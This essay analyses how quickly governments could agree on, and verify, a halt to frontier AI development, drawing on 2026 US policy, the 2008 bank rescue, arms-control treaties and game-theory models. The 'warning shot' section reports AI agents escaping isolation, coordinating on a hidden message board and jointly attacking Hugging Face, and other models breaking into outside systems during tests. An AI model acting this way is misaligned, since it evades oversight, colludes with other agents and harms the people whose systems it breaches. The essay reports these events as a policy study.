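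On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The document is two pages long, including signatures, and creates no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reads it as making self-regulation Washington's official response to a series of safety failures, though it leaves room for later laws.

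Almost six months after Anthropic's announcement, the federal government had adopted no standing rule for developers and had taken only one coercive action, against a single company, which was reversed within three weeks.

### One senator's objection

On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked the Senate to go further and pass a bill requiring frontier developers to adopt safety plans and give the government access to new models at least 45 days before release. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable standards. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, objected, which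 blocked the bill that day.

Senator Cruz's objection stopped Warner's AI safety bill, but the bill faced other obstacles. Warner had asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if any senator objects (Belmore 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill didn't have a number yet. Without that objection, it would still have needed support from the House, whose Speaker, Mike Johnson, thought the companies could police themselves, and from a president who had just told them to do so.

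Cruz said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, that federal standards must also deal with the patchwork of state laws, and that Congress must not legislate on AI "hastily". He had been working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) cited sources who said Cruz's bill was the only one with a chance before 2027. Nineteen days later the talks were at a standstill, and Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until after the November election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

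Members of Congress from both parties had been proposing AI safety rules a year earlier, as Roll Call's *AI rush prompts raft of guardrail proposals* (2025) shows, so "hastily" doesn't describe this history well. Congress had plenty of drafts but disagreed about whether to override state laws, which body should be in charge, and whether stricter rules would give China the lead. Faster procedures wouldn't have settled these disagreements.

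### The bank rescue of 2008

Congress can act within weeks when it is frightened enough. The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September 2008. Five days later the Treasury asked for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks, in a three-page proposal. The House voted it down on 29 September, and American shares lost more than a trillion dollars that day. The Senate passed a revised bill on 1 October, and the House passed it on 3 October. President Bush signed it the same afternoon, 18 days after Lehman's collapse.

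The stock market showed the loss from a "no" vote within hours. AI has produced no comparable signal. Its worst incidents so far have caused little loss, and the harm people fear most would not show up in a daily measure like stock prices.

In the spring of 2008, Treasury officials had also drafted a contingency plan for rescuing the banks, and paying out money is routine work for a treasury. For AI, the United States has some tools ready but not others. The government was able to use export controls even on a Friday evening, and Congress already has many bills on testing and reporting. But a halt would need inspectors, a register of chips and a legal definition of the training it forbids, and no US agency could supply all three at short notice.

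The third condition was a deadline. Banks had to fund themselves every morning, so each day of delay could bring another failure. Nobody knows after what date a law on superintelligence would be too late, and politicians find it easy to put off a decision that has no deadline. Of the three conditions, AI risk partly meets the second and barely meets the other two.

The comparison is even less encouraging because the rescue gave banks money, while a halt would forbid powerful companies to do what they most want to do. The better comparison is the Dodd-Frank Act, which restrained the banks afterwards. Congress passed it in July 2010, 22 months after Lehman failed, and regulators spent several more years writing the rules it called for.

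### A warning shot and the response to it

Many people who expect governments to be slow also expect a frightening incident to speed them up, and MIRI counts on something like that to make a treaty possible. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best test of this expectation so far.

The trouble had begun in early May. Nolan reports that OpenAI researchers later told a conference that the company's agents, struggling with security tasks, had started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. The notes grew into a message board where agents shared pieces of attacks and divided up the work. METR found in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed that their own models had got into other organisations'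 systems during tests.

Soon after the incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of the legal think tank LawAI said at a panel on them that companies' voluntary reports had proved insufficient. He called for mandatory reporting and a government response capability before the next major incident. Congress provided neither. Trump had ordered the August framework in June, before the incidents, so it was not a response to them. The September accord can count as a response, since it asks companies to make sure their models don't hack systems in unintended ways, but it is a promise from the companies whose controls had just failed.

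Congress became much more active in September, two months after the break-in. Gold attributes this to the public warnings of a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic, not to the break-in itself.

The strongest official reaction came from a state using existing law. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That was about four months after the break-in, which is fairly fast for a lawsuit, but a suit over past harm won't by itself prevent OpenAI from training its next model.

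One incident can't refute the idea that a warning shot would make governments act. This one did little damage and hurt no one, and Senator Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, said that a "catastrophic event" before the election should bring the Senate back to Washington. A worse incident might well have brought it back. But it would have to be large enough to override the objections of the president and the Speaker, and small enough to leave time for a law. People also draw different lessons from the same event. After July, Warner wanted mandatory standards, while Trump praised the companies for their "tremendous self-policing".

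### Preparing the decision in advance

If agreement is the slowest step and fright makes it faster, a sensible government would have everything else finished before the fright comes.

Standing powers do the most to shorten the lag, because an agency that already has the authority to act doesn't have to wait for a legislature, though it may still be slow to recognize a danger. Amodei has proposed a power to block AI releases, modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and limited to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order models shut down. The FAA's handling of the Boeing 737 MAX shows both the speed of such powers and their limits. In March 2019 the agency grounded the plane three days after a crash in Ethiopia, without needing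 a new law. But it had let the plane keep flying after an earlier crash killed 189 people less than five months before.

Triggers agreed in advance go further, because they commit a government to a response before it knows whose product will set it off. For example, a law could require training above a certain size to stop once any model passes a specified test of automated AI research. Legislators may find it easier to accept a restriction that begins under conditions they think unlikely. The test is the weak point, because developers would have a reason to stay just under the threshold, officials would face pressure not to declare that anyone had crossed it, and the threshold might be in the wrong place. The 2 June order contains a mild version, in which the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", but the agency considers only cyber abilities, and its decision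 triggers only a voluntary review.

Emergency rules can also carry an expiry date. In the 2008 financial rescue, the Treasury's authority to buy assets ran out after two years. An expiry date makes it easier to vote for a measure that may prove mistaken, and it forces legislators to reconsider the measure later. But if a halt to AI development had an expiry date, each renewal would give legislators another chance to abandon it.

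Laws that require companies to report incidents help with the first step, recognition, and have been the easiest remedy for legislators to adopt. They cost companies little and don't depend on anyone knowing in advance which danger will matter. Under a 72-hour rule, the Australian government would have learned of the Medicare breach in June, provided that OpenAI had noticed it. But reports are of limited use if the agency that receives them can't investigate or order anyone to stop.

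Cruz raises the main objection to all of this, and Amodei supports it with better evidence. Anthropic has written safety requirements for its own future models, and Amodei says that with a rigid list, minor points will probably take up 95 per cent of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from it. A company can revise its list in a few weeks, but a legislature may be stuck with its mistake for a decade. Newsom's veto of SB 1047 rested on a similar worry, as did Collingridge's story about the dust, in its way.

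In the 2008 financial rescue, Congress voted money for buying bad mortgage assets, which proved to be the wrong approach. Within two weeks the Treasury was putting capital directly into banks instead, which it could do because the law defined very broadly what it might buy. This suggests that a law passed quickly can still work despite its errors if it grants an adaptable power and leaves the details to people who can change them.

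The drawback of acting this fast is that it relies on official discretion, which can be used without limits, as in June 2026, when a company the administration disliked was sent a letter that gave no reasons. Even then, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it wanted a transparent process set out in statute and grounded in technical facts. Requiring the government to give reasons, publish tests and allow a quick appeal would add some days, which is very little compared with the 23 months California needed for a reporting law.

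A rule that stops the largest training runs is also harder to criticize as badly aimed than a list of required safety tests, since it doesn't depend on guessing which danger will appear first. It could, however, stop work that would have done no harm, and that mistake would do far more damage than requiring a useless test. This is a reason to be careful about when to use such a power, but a much weaker reason not to have it ready.

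## How long rival powers take to agree, and how long their agreements last

A government can order its own companies to stop, but a lasting halt would need an agreement between rivals, at least the United States and China. Rivals have agreed to limit dangerous technologies before, but usually slowly. Six of the agreements below took effect, a median of about eight years after the first serious warning or proposal.

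| Agreement | First serious warning or proposal | Signed | In force | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan (international control of atomic energy) | June 1946 | Never | Never | Deadlocked by 1948; first Soviet atomic test in August 1949 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | April 1954 | August 1963 | October 1963 | In force |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | October 1958 | July 1968 | March 1970 | In force; North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 |
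| Biological Weapons Convention | August 1968 | April 1972 | March 1975 | In force, without inspections |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | January 1967 | May 1972 | October 1972 | The United States withdrew in June 2002 |
| Montreal Protocol (chemicals that destroy ozone) | June 1974 | September 1987 | January 1989 | In force in every UN member state |
| New START (limits on long-range nuclear weapons) | April 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | Russia suspended its part in 2023; expired in February 2026 |

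Eight years is a rough figure, because the starting dates are partly a matter of judgement, but it is a very long time in AI. Eight years before December 2026, OpenAI had not released GPT-2, a model that could barely keep a story consistent for a page. New START was negotiated much faster than the others, but it replaced an existing treaty, and the negotiators could reuse many of the earlier treaty's definitions and inspection procedures.

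The two treaties in the table that only Washington and Moscow signed have ended, the ABM Treaty after almost 30 years and New START after 15. The agreements with many members survive, at least on paper, but wide membership doesn't guarantee survival. The Open Skies Treaty and the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe each had more than twenty members, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* lists both among the treaties that states had already abandoned when Russia suspended its part in New START's transparency process. The pandemic had stopped New START's on-site inspections in March 2020 and they never resumed, so they covered only nine of the treaty's fifteen years.

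A halt meant to give safety researchers three years could succeed even if it lasted less time than any of these treaties, but one that had to last several decades would need to outlast most arms agreements between great powers.

### The test ban

In March 1954, an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A month later, India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to nuclear testing. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened formal talks in October 1958 and stopped testing while they talked, without a treaty or inspections.

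This informal pause, which lasted 34 months, is one of the closest precedents for a pause in AI development. In September 1961, after giving two days' notice, the Soviet Union began a long series of tests for which it had secretly prepared. The United States had let its own preparations lapse and did not resume testing in the atmosphere until the following April. So rivals can stop for nearly three years on trust alone, but a side that prepares to restart during the pause gains a head start.

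The talks stalled over underground explosions, which the instruments of the time could not always distinguish from earthquakes. The Americans wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, but the Soviets regarded inspectors as spies. By early 1963 the United States was asking for seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union was offering three.

The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had made John F. Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev keener to reach an agreement. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a nuclear test ban that left out underground tests. The Americans and British had proposed such a treaty almost a year earlier. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished on 25 July, and the treaty was in force by October.

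The negotiators finished the 1963 test ban treaty in ten days because they had dropped the ban on underground tests, which nobody could verify from outside. Each country could detect explosions in the air, under water and in space with its own instruments. The treaty sharply reduced the fallout that had alarmed Nehru, but it didn't slow the arms race. Both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before, almost all of them underground. France and China never signed and went on testing in the atmosphere for another decade or more.

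A similar AI treaty would limit only the training runs that need data centres too large to hide. Rivals might agree to that fairly quickly. Developers would then have a strong reason to work on smaller runs and better methods, just as bomb designers moved their tests underground.

### The Montreal Protocol

The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in June 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, would damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978. An international convention followed in March 1985, but it set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Negotiations on limits began in December 1986 and took nine months.

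The first version of the Montreal Protocol only required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Three years later, its members agreed to phase them out. The protocol lets members tighten existing limits by a vote that binds everyone, without each parliament ratifying the change. An AI agreement would need a similar way to tighten its limits, because a fixed training cap would become weaker each year as methods improved.

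The Montreal Protocol was affordable because chemical companies found replacements for CFCs faster and more cheaply than they had predicted. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of the revenue of DuPont, the largest producer, and the company expected to profit from selling the replacements. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol would cost Americans about $21 billion and bring them benefits worth more than $3.5 trillion, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. By its figures, the United States would have had a net gain of more than $1.3 trillion even if no other country had cut its CFCs.

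Trade penalties put pressure on countries that found the bargain less attractive. Members could not trade CFCs with non-members or, later, import products containing CFCs from them, so a country that stayed out would lose its suppliers and some of its export markets. Poor countries also got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, money from a common fund.

Some producers cheated anyway. Atmospheric scientists reported in 2018 that emissions of one banned gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. A year later they traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again. The scientists detected the violation by sampling air hundreds of kilometres away, without inspecting any factories. Detection took about six years. That delay did limited harm to the ozone layer, but it would be far too long for catching a secret AI project.

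### The Biological Weapons Convention

President Nixon gave up America's biological weapons in 1969, after concluding that they were of little military use to a country with nuclear ones. This made it easy to agree on a ban, and the negotiators left out inspections. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Within about two years of signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that developed medicines and vaccines. Together with military institutes, it employed tens of thousands of people in what became the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not learn the scale of the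 programme until the director of one of its institutes defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to it only in 1992.

Even then, the American and British governments mostly pressed Moscow in private, because they did not want to weaken the reformist Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. Critics of arms control see this as typical. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the US government is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process, and that it keeps to agreements long after its opponents have stopped.

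The lack of inspections also harmed Soviet trust in the United States. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were running a secret programme too. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured the American sites and found nothing. Inspections might have reassured some of the people who were cheating, as well as exposing them.

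Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add inspections between 1995 and 2001. The United States rejected the resulting proposal, saying it would not catch determined cheats and would put the secrets of American companies and biodefence laboratories at risk.

The Soviet programme is strong evidence that a great power will break a treaty it has signed when nobody can check, and that civilian work provides good cover. It is weaker evidence that cheating achieves much, since the Soviet Union gained no decisive advantage from its biological weapons and the convention outlasted it. A War on the Rocks analysis of future arms control argues that people often misunderstand the effects of violations, and that states have reached agreements in tense times as well as calm ones. But an agreement on superintelligence would have to prevent violations on the Soviet scale, because a single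 successful one might leave no chance to respond.

### What inspectors see besides violations

The quarrels over seismic inspections and biological laboratories had the same cause. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why rival states seldom agree to limit their weapons. An arms race is expensive for both sides and often leaves the balance of power about where it was, so both would save money by agreeing to that balance without the race. Fear of cheating does not fully explain why they don't, because a state can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in.

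Their answer is that an inspection that shows whether a base contains forbidden weapons may also show how to attack the base. A deal therefore requires inspections thorough enough to deter cheating but limited enough that the inspecting side is not tempted to exploit what it learns. If any inspection thorough enough to deter cheating would reveal too much to be safe, no deal is possible.

A simplified form of their model shows what determines the lower limit. Suppose a state that secretly arms has a chance λ of succeeding in a given period and, if it doesn't succeed, a chance τ of being caught. Success or discovery ends the deal. Let S be the most that the deal can offer the state for complying, and G the gain from having the new weapon. Ignoring the cost of the attempt and any discount for the future, the state will comply if

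[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G

Suppose, with made-up values, that S is 10, G is 50 and an attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. The other side then needs at least a 44 per cent chance of catching a failed attempt. If the chance of success rises to 15 per cent, it needs at least 71 per cent. AI that speeds up AI research would raise λ, so a deal that was just good enough when the parties signed it might not be a year later.

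Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods whose arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but failed to limit aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies could count the hulls. Only inspectors could have verified a limit on aircraft, because a factory making airliners could switch to bombers. Britain refused to admit inspectors, partly to hide how dangerously low its stocks of war material were.

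In Iraq after 1991, UN inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that had hidden his weapons programmes. That office was also responsible for his personal security, and the CIA had placed agents in the inspection teams while it was trying to have him overthrown. Saddam obstructed the inspectors even after he had suspended the programmes. American officials concluded that he must be hiding weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

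Better verification methods sometimes made agreement possible. Negotiations to freeze the number of missiles failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded in 1972, by which time satellites could count missile silos. In the early 1980s, the United States demanded "anytime anywhere" inspections for a treaty on medium-range missiles, until American officials realised they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty allowed intrusive inspections at fewer sites. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor showed whether a missile leaving the plant was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

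Other scholars put more weight on politics, and some earlier work treated domestic opposition as the main obstacle to agreement. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks object mainly because the other side refuses inspections strict enough to satisfy them. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* points out that the design of inspections matters only once both sides are open to a deal. According to New Books Network's summary of Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), the uncertainty created by political change at home, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible. The INF Treaty fits this account, since the successful talks began in 1985, the year Gorbachev came to power.

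If inspection is the main obstacle to a treaty, engineers could solve much of the problem before any government wants one. If the main obstacle is political, their work would go unused until an election or a crisis changed leaders' minds. The test ban gives some support to both explanations, because a crisis made leaders willing to agree and a narrower treaty removed the need for inspectors.

### When joining pays

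A treaty can also fail because countries are tempted to let others do the work. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that because no world government can enforce a treaty, it lasts only if every member does better by joining and complying than by staying out.

A treaty that holds without outside enforcement can end up with few members, even when every country would be better off if all of them joined. Suppose ten countries can each cut pollution at a cost of 2.5, and each cut gives every country a benefit of 1. If all ten make the cut, each gains 10 at a cost of 2.5, so each is 7.5 better off. But the treaty that holds without enforcement has only three members, each with a net benefit of 0.5. If one left, the other two would gain only 2 each for the same cost and would stop cutting, so the country that left would lose its benefit too. A fourth country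 gets 3 by staying out, without cutting its own pollution, and would get a net benefit of only 1.5 by joining, so it stays out.

A trade penalty changes this. If outsiders lose trade worth more than 1.5, the fourth country joins, and the other six join for the same reason. Barrett explained the success of the Montreal Protocol in roughly this way. Outsiders must also believe that the members are willing to impose the penalty and lose some trade themselves.

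The ozone treaty could start with some countries missing because the ozone layer would recover even if a few small countries kept using CFCs. A halt to AI development would depend on fewer countries, but if a single developer could build superintelligence, one capable outsider might be enough to make the halt fail.

Diplomats negotiating the ozone agreement also had an estimate of the damage that made restraint look well worth the cost. The American and Chinese governments share no such estimate for superintelligence. A government that doubted the danger might see a trade penalty large enough to change its mind as hostile.

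### How AI compares

AI is worth far more to its makers than CFCs were to DuPont. Better models are the main product OpenAI and Anthropic sell, and a halt would remove their reason to invest in the next generation. The nearest thing to a substitute would be existing models and specialised tools. Aguirre (2026) heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the most dangerous work. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, he says that controllable tools can drive scientific discovery and cure diseases. If he is right, a halt would sacrifice much less than it seems to. But investors are paying for something more ambitious, and they may not accept these tools as readily as refrigerator makers accepted substitutes for CFCs.

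Private companies, rather than armies, build most frontier AI, and Coe and Vaynman note that inspections are less risky where civilian firms run the sites and few military secrets lie nearby. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, written in 2025, describes the leading Chinese developers as civilian companies with little or no connection to the military. Inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, so trade secrets need not rule out inspection. However, the secrets in an AI data centre are unusually valuable, because a rival that copied a model could gain most of the leader's advantage at once, whereas a stolen chemical formula would let it make only one product.

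AI has both civilian and military uses, as aircraft did in the 1930s, but its uses are harder to separate. An airliner has to be rebuilt before it can drop bombs, whereas the same AI model can write a company's software and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the resulting dilemma, in which states want to limit military competition but don't want to give up valuable civilian uses.

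Governments can avoid having to tell military uses from civilian ones by restricting both, but they then lose civilian benefits too. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have banned all motor vehicles, civilian and military, which spies could have checked without inspectors. A training cap would work the same way. It would apply to every large training run, so inspectors would not have to ask what a model was for. The interwar powers never considered giving up the car, and governments will accept a training cap only if they think the lost benefits are bearable.

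The bottleneck in chip-making favours a halt more than any other feature of AI development, and large data centres, like battleships, are slow to build and hard to hide. The Non-Proliferation Treaty benefited from a similar bottleneck, because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium and both are hard to make. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that there might be 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s, and today there are nine. But ordinary businesses across the world already use chips, which was never true of bomb material.

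The bottleneck also depends on China remaining behind in chipmaking. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China was probably "many years behind" in building its own chip industry (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If negotiations took as long as the median treaty above, the bottleneck might be gone before they finished.

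American chip controls already resemble the trade penalties of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty. But countries could escape those penalties by joining the treaty, while nobody has offered China the best American chips in exchange for limits on AI. That difference probably matters a great deal. The Cairo Review blames the controls for blocking an international safety regime, since no set of rules can work worldwide without China. This is partly right, but the controls also give Washington something to offer. It could trade chips for verified limits, using the controls as the ozone treaty used trade penalties.

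The most discouraging precedent is that states gave up things for which they had substitutes. The nuclear powers stopped testing in the air when they could test underground, and Nixon gave up biological weapons because he had hydrogen bombs. The clearest attempt to prevent a race for a weapon that both sides thought decisive was the Baruch Plan of 1946, and it failed. The United States proposed that an international authority own all dangerous atomic facilities and punish violators, with no country able to veto the punishment. The United States would surrender its own bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it was already building its own.

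The follower in an AI halt would face the same problem, since it would have to freeze while the leader kept a better system. But the gap is smaller today. In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, while Chinese AI models are now only months behind American ones. A freeze between near-equals may be easier to accept than one that preserves a monopoly, although each side may also think it can win the race.

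Governments also use arms control to gain an advantage. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, shows that the Nixon administration used the ABM Treaty to pursue disarmament, stability and American advantage at once. Such mixed motives can help a treaty pass, because officials who don't care about the danger may support it for other reasons. They also give the other side grounds for suspicion. If Washington proposed a halt to AI development while it was ahead, officials in Beijing would reasonably ask whether it wanted to reduce the danger or keep its lead.

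One expert said in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that slowing the AI race could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. AI's dual use and commercial value surely do make agreement harder. But AI negotiators would start from a better position than those who dealt with biological weapons, because fewer parties would need to agree and the hardware is easier to see.

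### Where diplomacy stands

Governments discussed AI a great deal in the autumn of 2026, but the resulting commitments varied widely in strength. An agreement to hold talks obliges governments only to meet. A pledge obliges them to act in a certain way, but others have to trust them to do it. A halt would need a verifiable limit, which is a rule that each side can check the other is keeping.

| Step | Date | Kind | Content |
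|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | July 2026 | Talks | Discussion among delegations from 163 countries |
| US-China AI dialogue | September 2026 | Talks | Exchange of views on risks and benefits |
| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | Talks | A line of communication for AI incidents |
| Declaration by 22 countries | September 2026 | Pledge | AI must stay under human control |
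| US-China understanding on military AI | November 2026 | Pledge, apparently only spoken | Humans must take part in major military decisions |
| "Manchester Compact" | Proposed for 2027 | Probably a pledge | Human oversight, disclosure, independent checks, beneficial use |

None of these is a verifiable limit.

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel at a summit in Washington in late September. The official Chinese list of outcomes, in China Military's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), puts AI seventh. The two sides agreed to exchange views and to hold the next meeting in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that some experts valued the working-level contacts because they could keep problems from escalating.

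The channel could help if, for example, an American model escaped during a test and attacked Chinese computers, and Beijing had to decide within hours whether Washington had ordered the attack. But Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel also helps only if both sides answer, and China's defence minister declined to take his American counterpart's call after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

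The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without human involvement. Voice of America (November 2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, did not find this agreement in any written statement released after the talks. Trump said the two countries needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account mentioned keeping AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work.

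The pledge resembles one from November 2024, when President Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House included that pledge in its written account. The newer understanding is broader but less firmly recorded. It would be hard to verify, because an outsider can't see whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it. It also places no limit on how capable AI may become. Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with the competition between the two countries, in which he wanted American companies to keep their lead. The same week, the Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips in overseas data centres.

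The United Nations has moved steadily but slowly. It set up an advisory body in 2023, and all 193 members adopted a Global Digital Compact in 2024 (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?*). The General Assembly created a scientific panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. The panel has presented its first report, and the first Dialogue attracted more than 3,000 participants. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission who helped create both bodies, told Stokel-Walker that members' next chance to review the bodies' mandates, and perhaps give them more power, would come in 2027 or 2028.

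The ozone negotiations depended on governments accepting the same evidence, so a UN scientific panel could still help the governments that host AI companies to agree, though the UN cannot force them to. In September the UN panel warned that current safeguards were "unravelling", and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI, as Aguirre recounts. That week 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted their declaration on human control, but Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Nighat Dad, a former member of the panel, told Stokel-Walker that the power to slow AI lay with a few AI companies and the governments that host them.

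Britain wants to seek an AI agreement through the G20, the group of large economies that it will chair in 2027. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed the Manchester Compact in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). The G20 is a more promising forum than a meeting of allies because it includes both the United States and China. Of the compact's four subjects, independent checks come closest to verification, though much would depend on whether the checkers answered to the companies, their own governments or an international body. Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Slow progress on the compact could therefore delay domestic rules too.

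The United States and the Soviet Union signed the nuclear test ban less than seven weeks after they agreed, on 20 June 1963, to set up their hotline, but they had been negotiating the ban for almost five years and had a draft ready. The United States and China have given no public sign of negotiating a limit on frontier AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they still have tariffs to settle.

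## Which game the rivals are playing

People who think no halt could last often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, where racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Their critics describe it as a stag hunt, where stopping is better if the rival stops too. Either description can be correct, depending on the payoffs, and above all on how likely each government thinks a race is to end in catastrophe for everyone.

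### One race at two levels of risk

Suppose two countries each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. All the numbers here are invented. If only one country races, it wins and gets 1, while its rival gets 0.1. If both pause, each gets 0.6, and if both race, each gets 0.5. A catastrophe is worth 0 to both, so whenever either country races, each multiplies its payoff by the chance of avoiding one. The table shows the results if the countries believe the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent with one racer and 30 per cent with two, and if they believe it is 50 and 60 per cent.

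| What happens | Value to you without a catastrophe | At risks of 20% and 30% | At risks of 50% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| You race, your rival pauses | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both pause | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Both race | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| You pause, your rival races | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

At the lower risks, racing gets a country 0.8 instead of 0.6 if its rival pauses, and 0.35 instead of 0.08 if its rival races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries end up with 0.35. At the higher risks, a lone racer expects only 0.5, so a country whose rival has paused does better to pause as well. The game is then a stag hunt, and both mutual restraint and mutual racing are equilibria. Mutual racing remains one because a country facing a racing rival gets 0.2 by racing and only 0.05 by pausing.

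A country in this stag hunt should pause only if it is at least 60 per cent confident that its rival will too. The threshold is above 50 per cent because the country loses more by pausing when its rival races (0.15) than by racing when its rival pauses (0.1).

With these values, the game changes when the risk from a lone racer passes 40 per cent. The figure is high because the example treats a catastrophe as only slightly worse than defeat. If you think extinction would be far worse and give it a value of minus 5, the game changes at about 7 per cent. Two people can therefore agree on the probability of catastrophe and still disagree about which game the rivals are playing.

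### When governments disagree about the danger

Suppose one government believes the lower figures and the other believes the higher ones. The unworried government races whatever its rival does. The worried one can predict this, and it races too because pausing against a racer would get it only 0.05, even though it expects a 60 per cent chance of catastrophe. The only equilibrium is then for both to race, so persuading just one government of the higher figures is not enough to stop them.

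Restraint can fail even if both governments are worried. If each thinks there is an even chance that the other is unworried, neither can be more than 50 per cent confident that the other will pause, and each needs to be 60 per cent confident before it will pause itself. Both therefore race, although each would have stopped if it had known that the other was worried too.

The research organisation RAND has published a model in which such beliefs decide the outcome. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, consider two countries developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either develops it at a normal pace or accelerates by neglecting safety. Let A be the value of getting AGI first, B the value of getting it second, x the chance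 that a careful country still beats an accelerating one, and c the cost to everyone of the dangers that acceleration creates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

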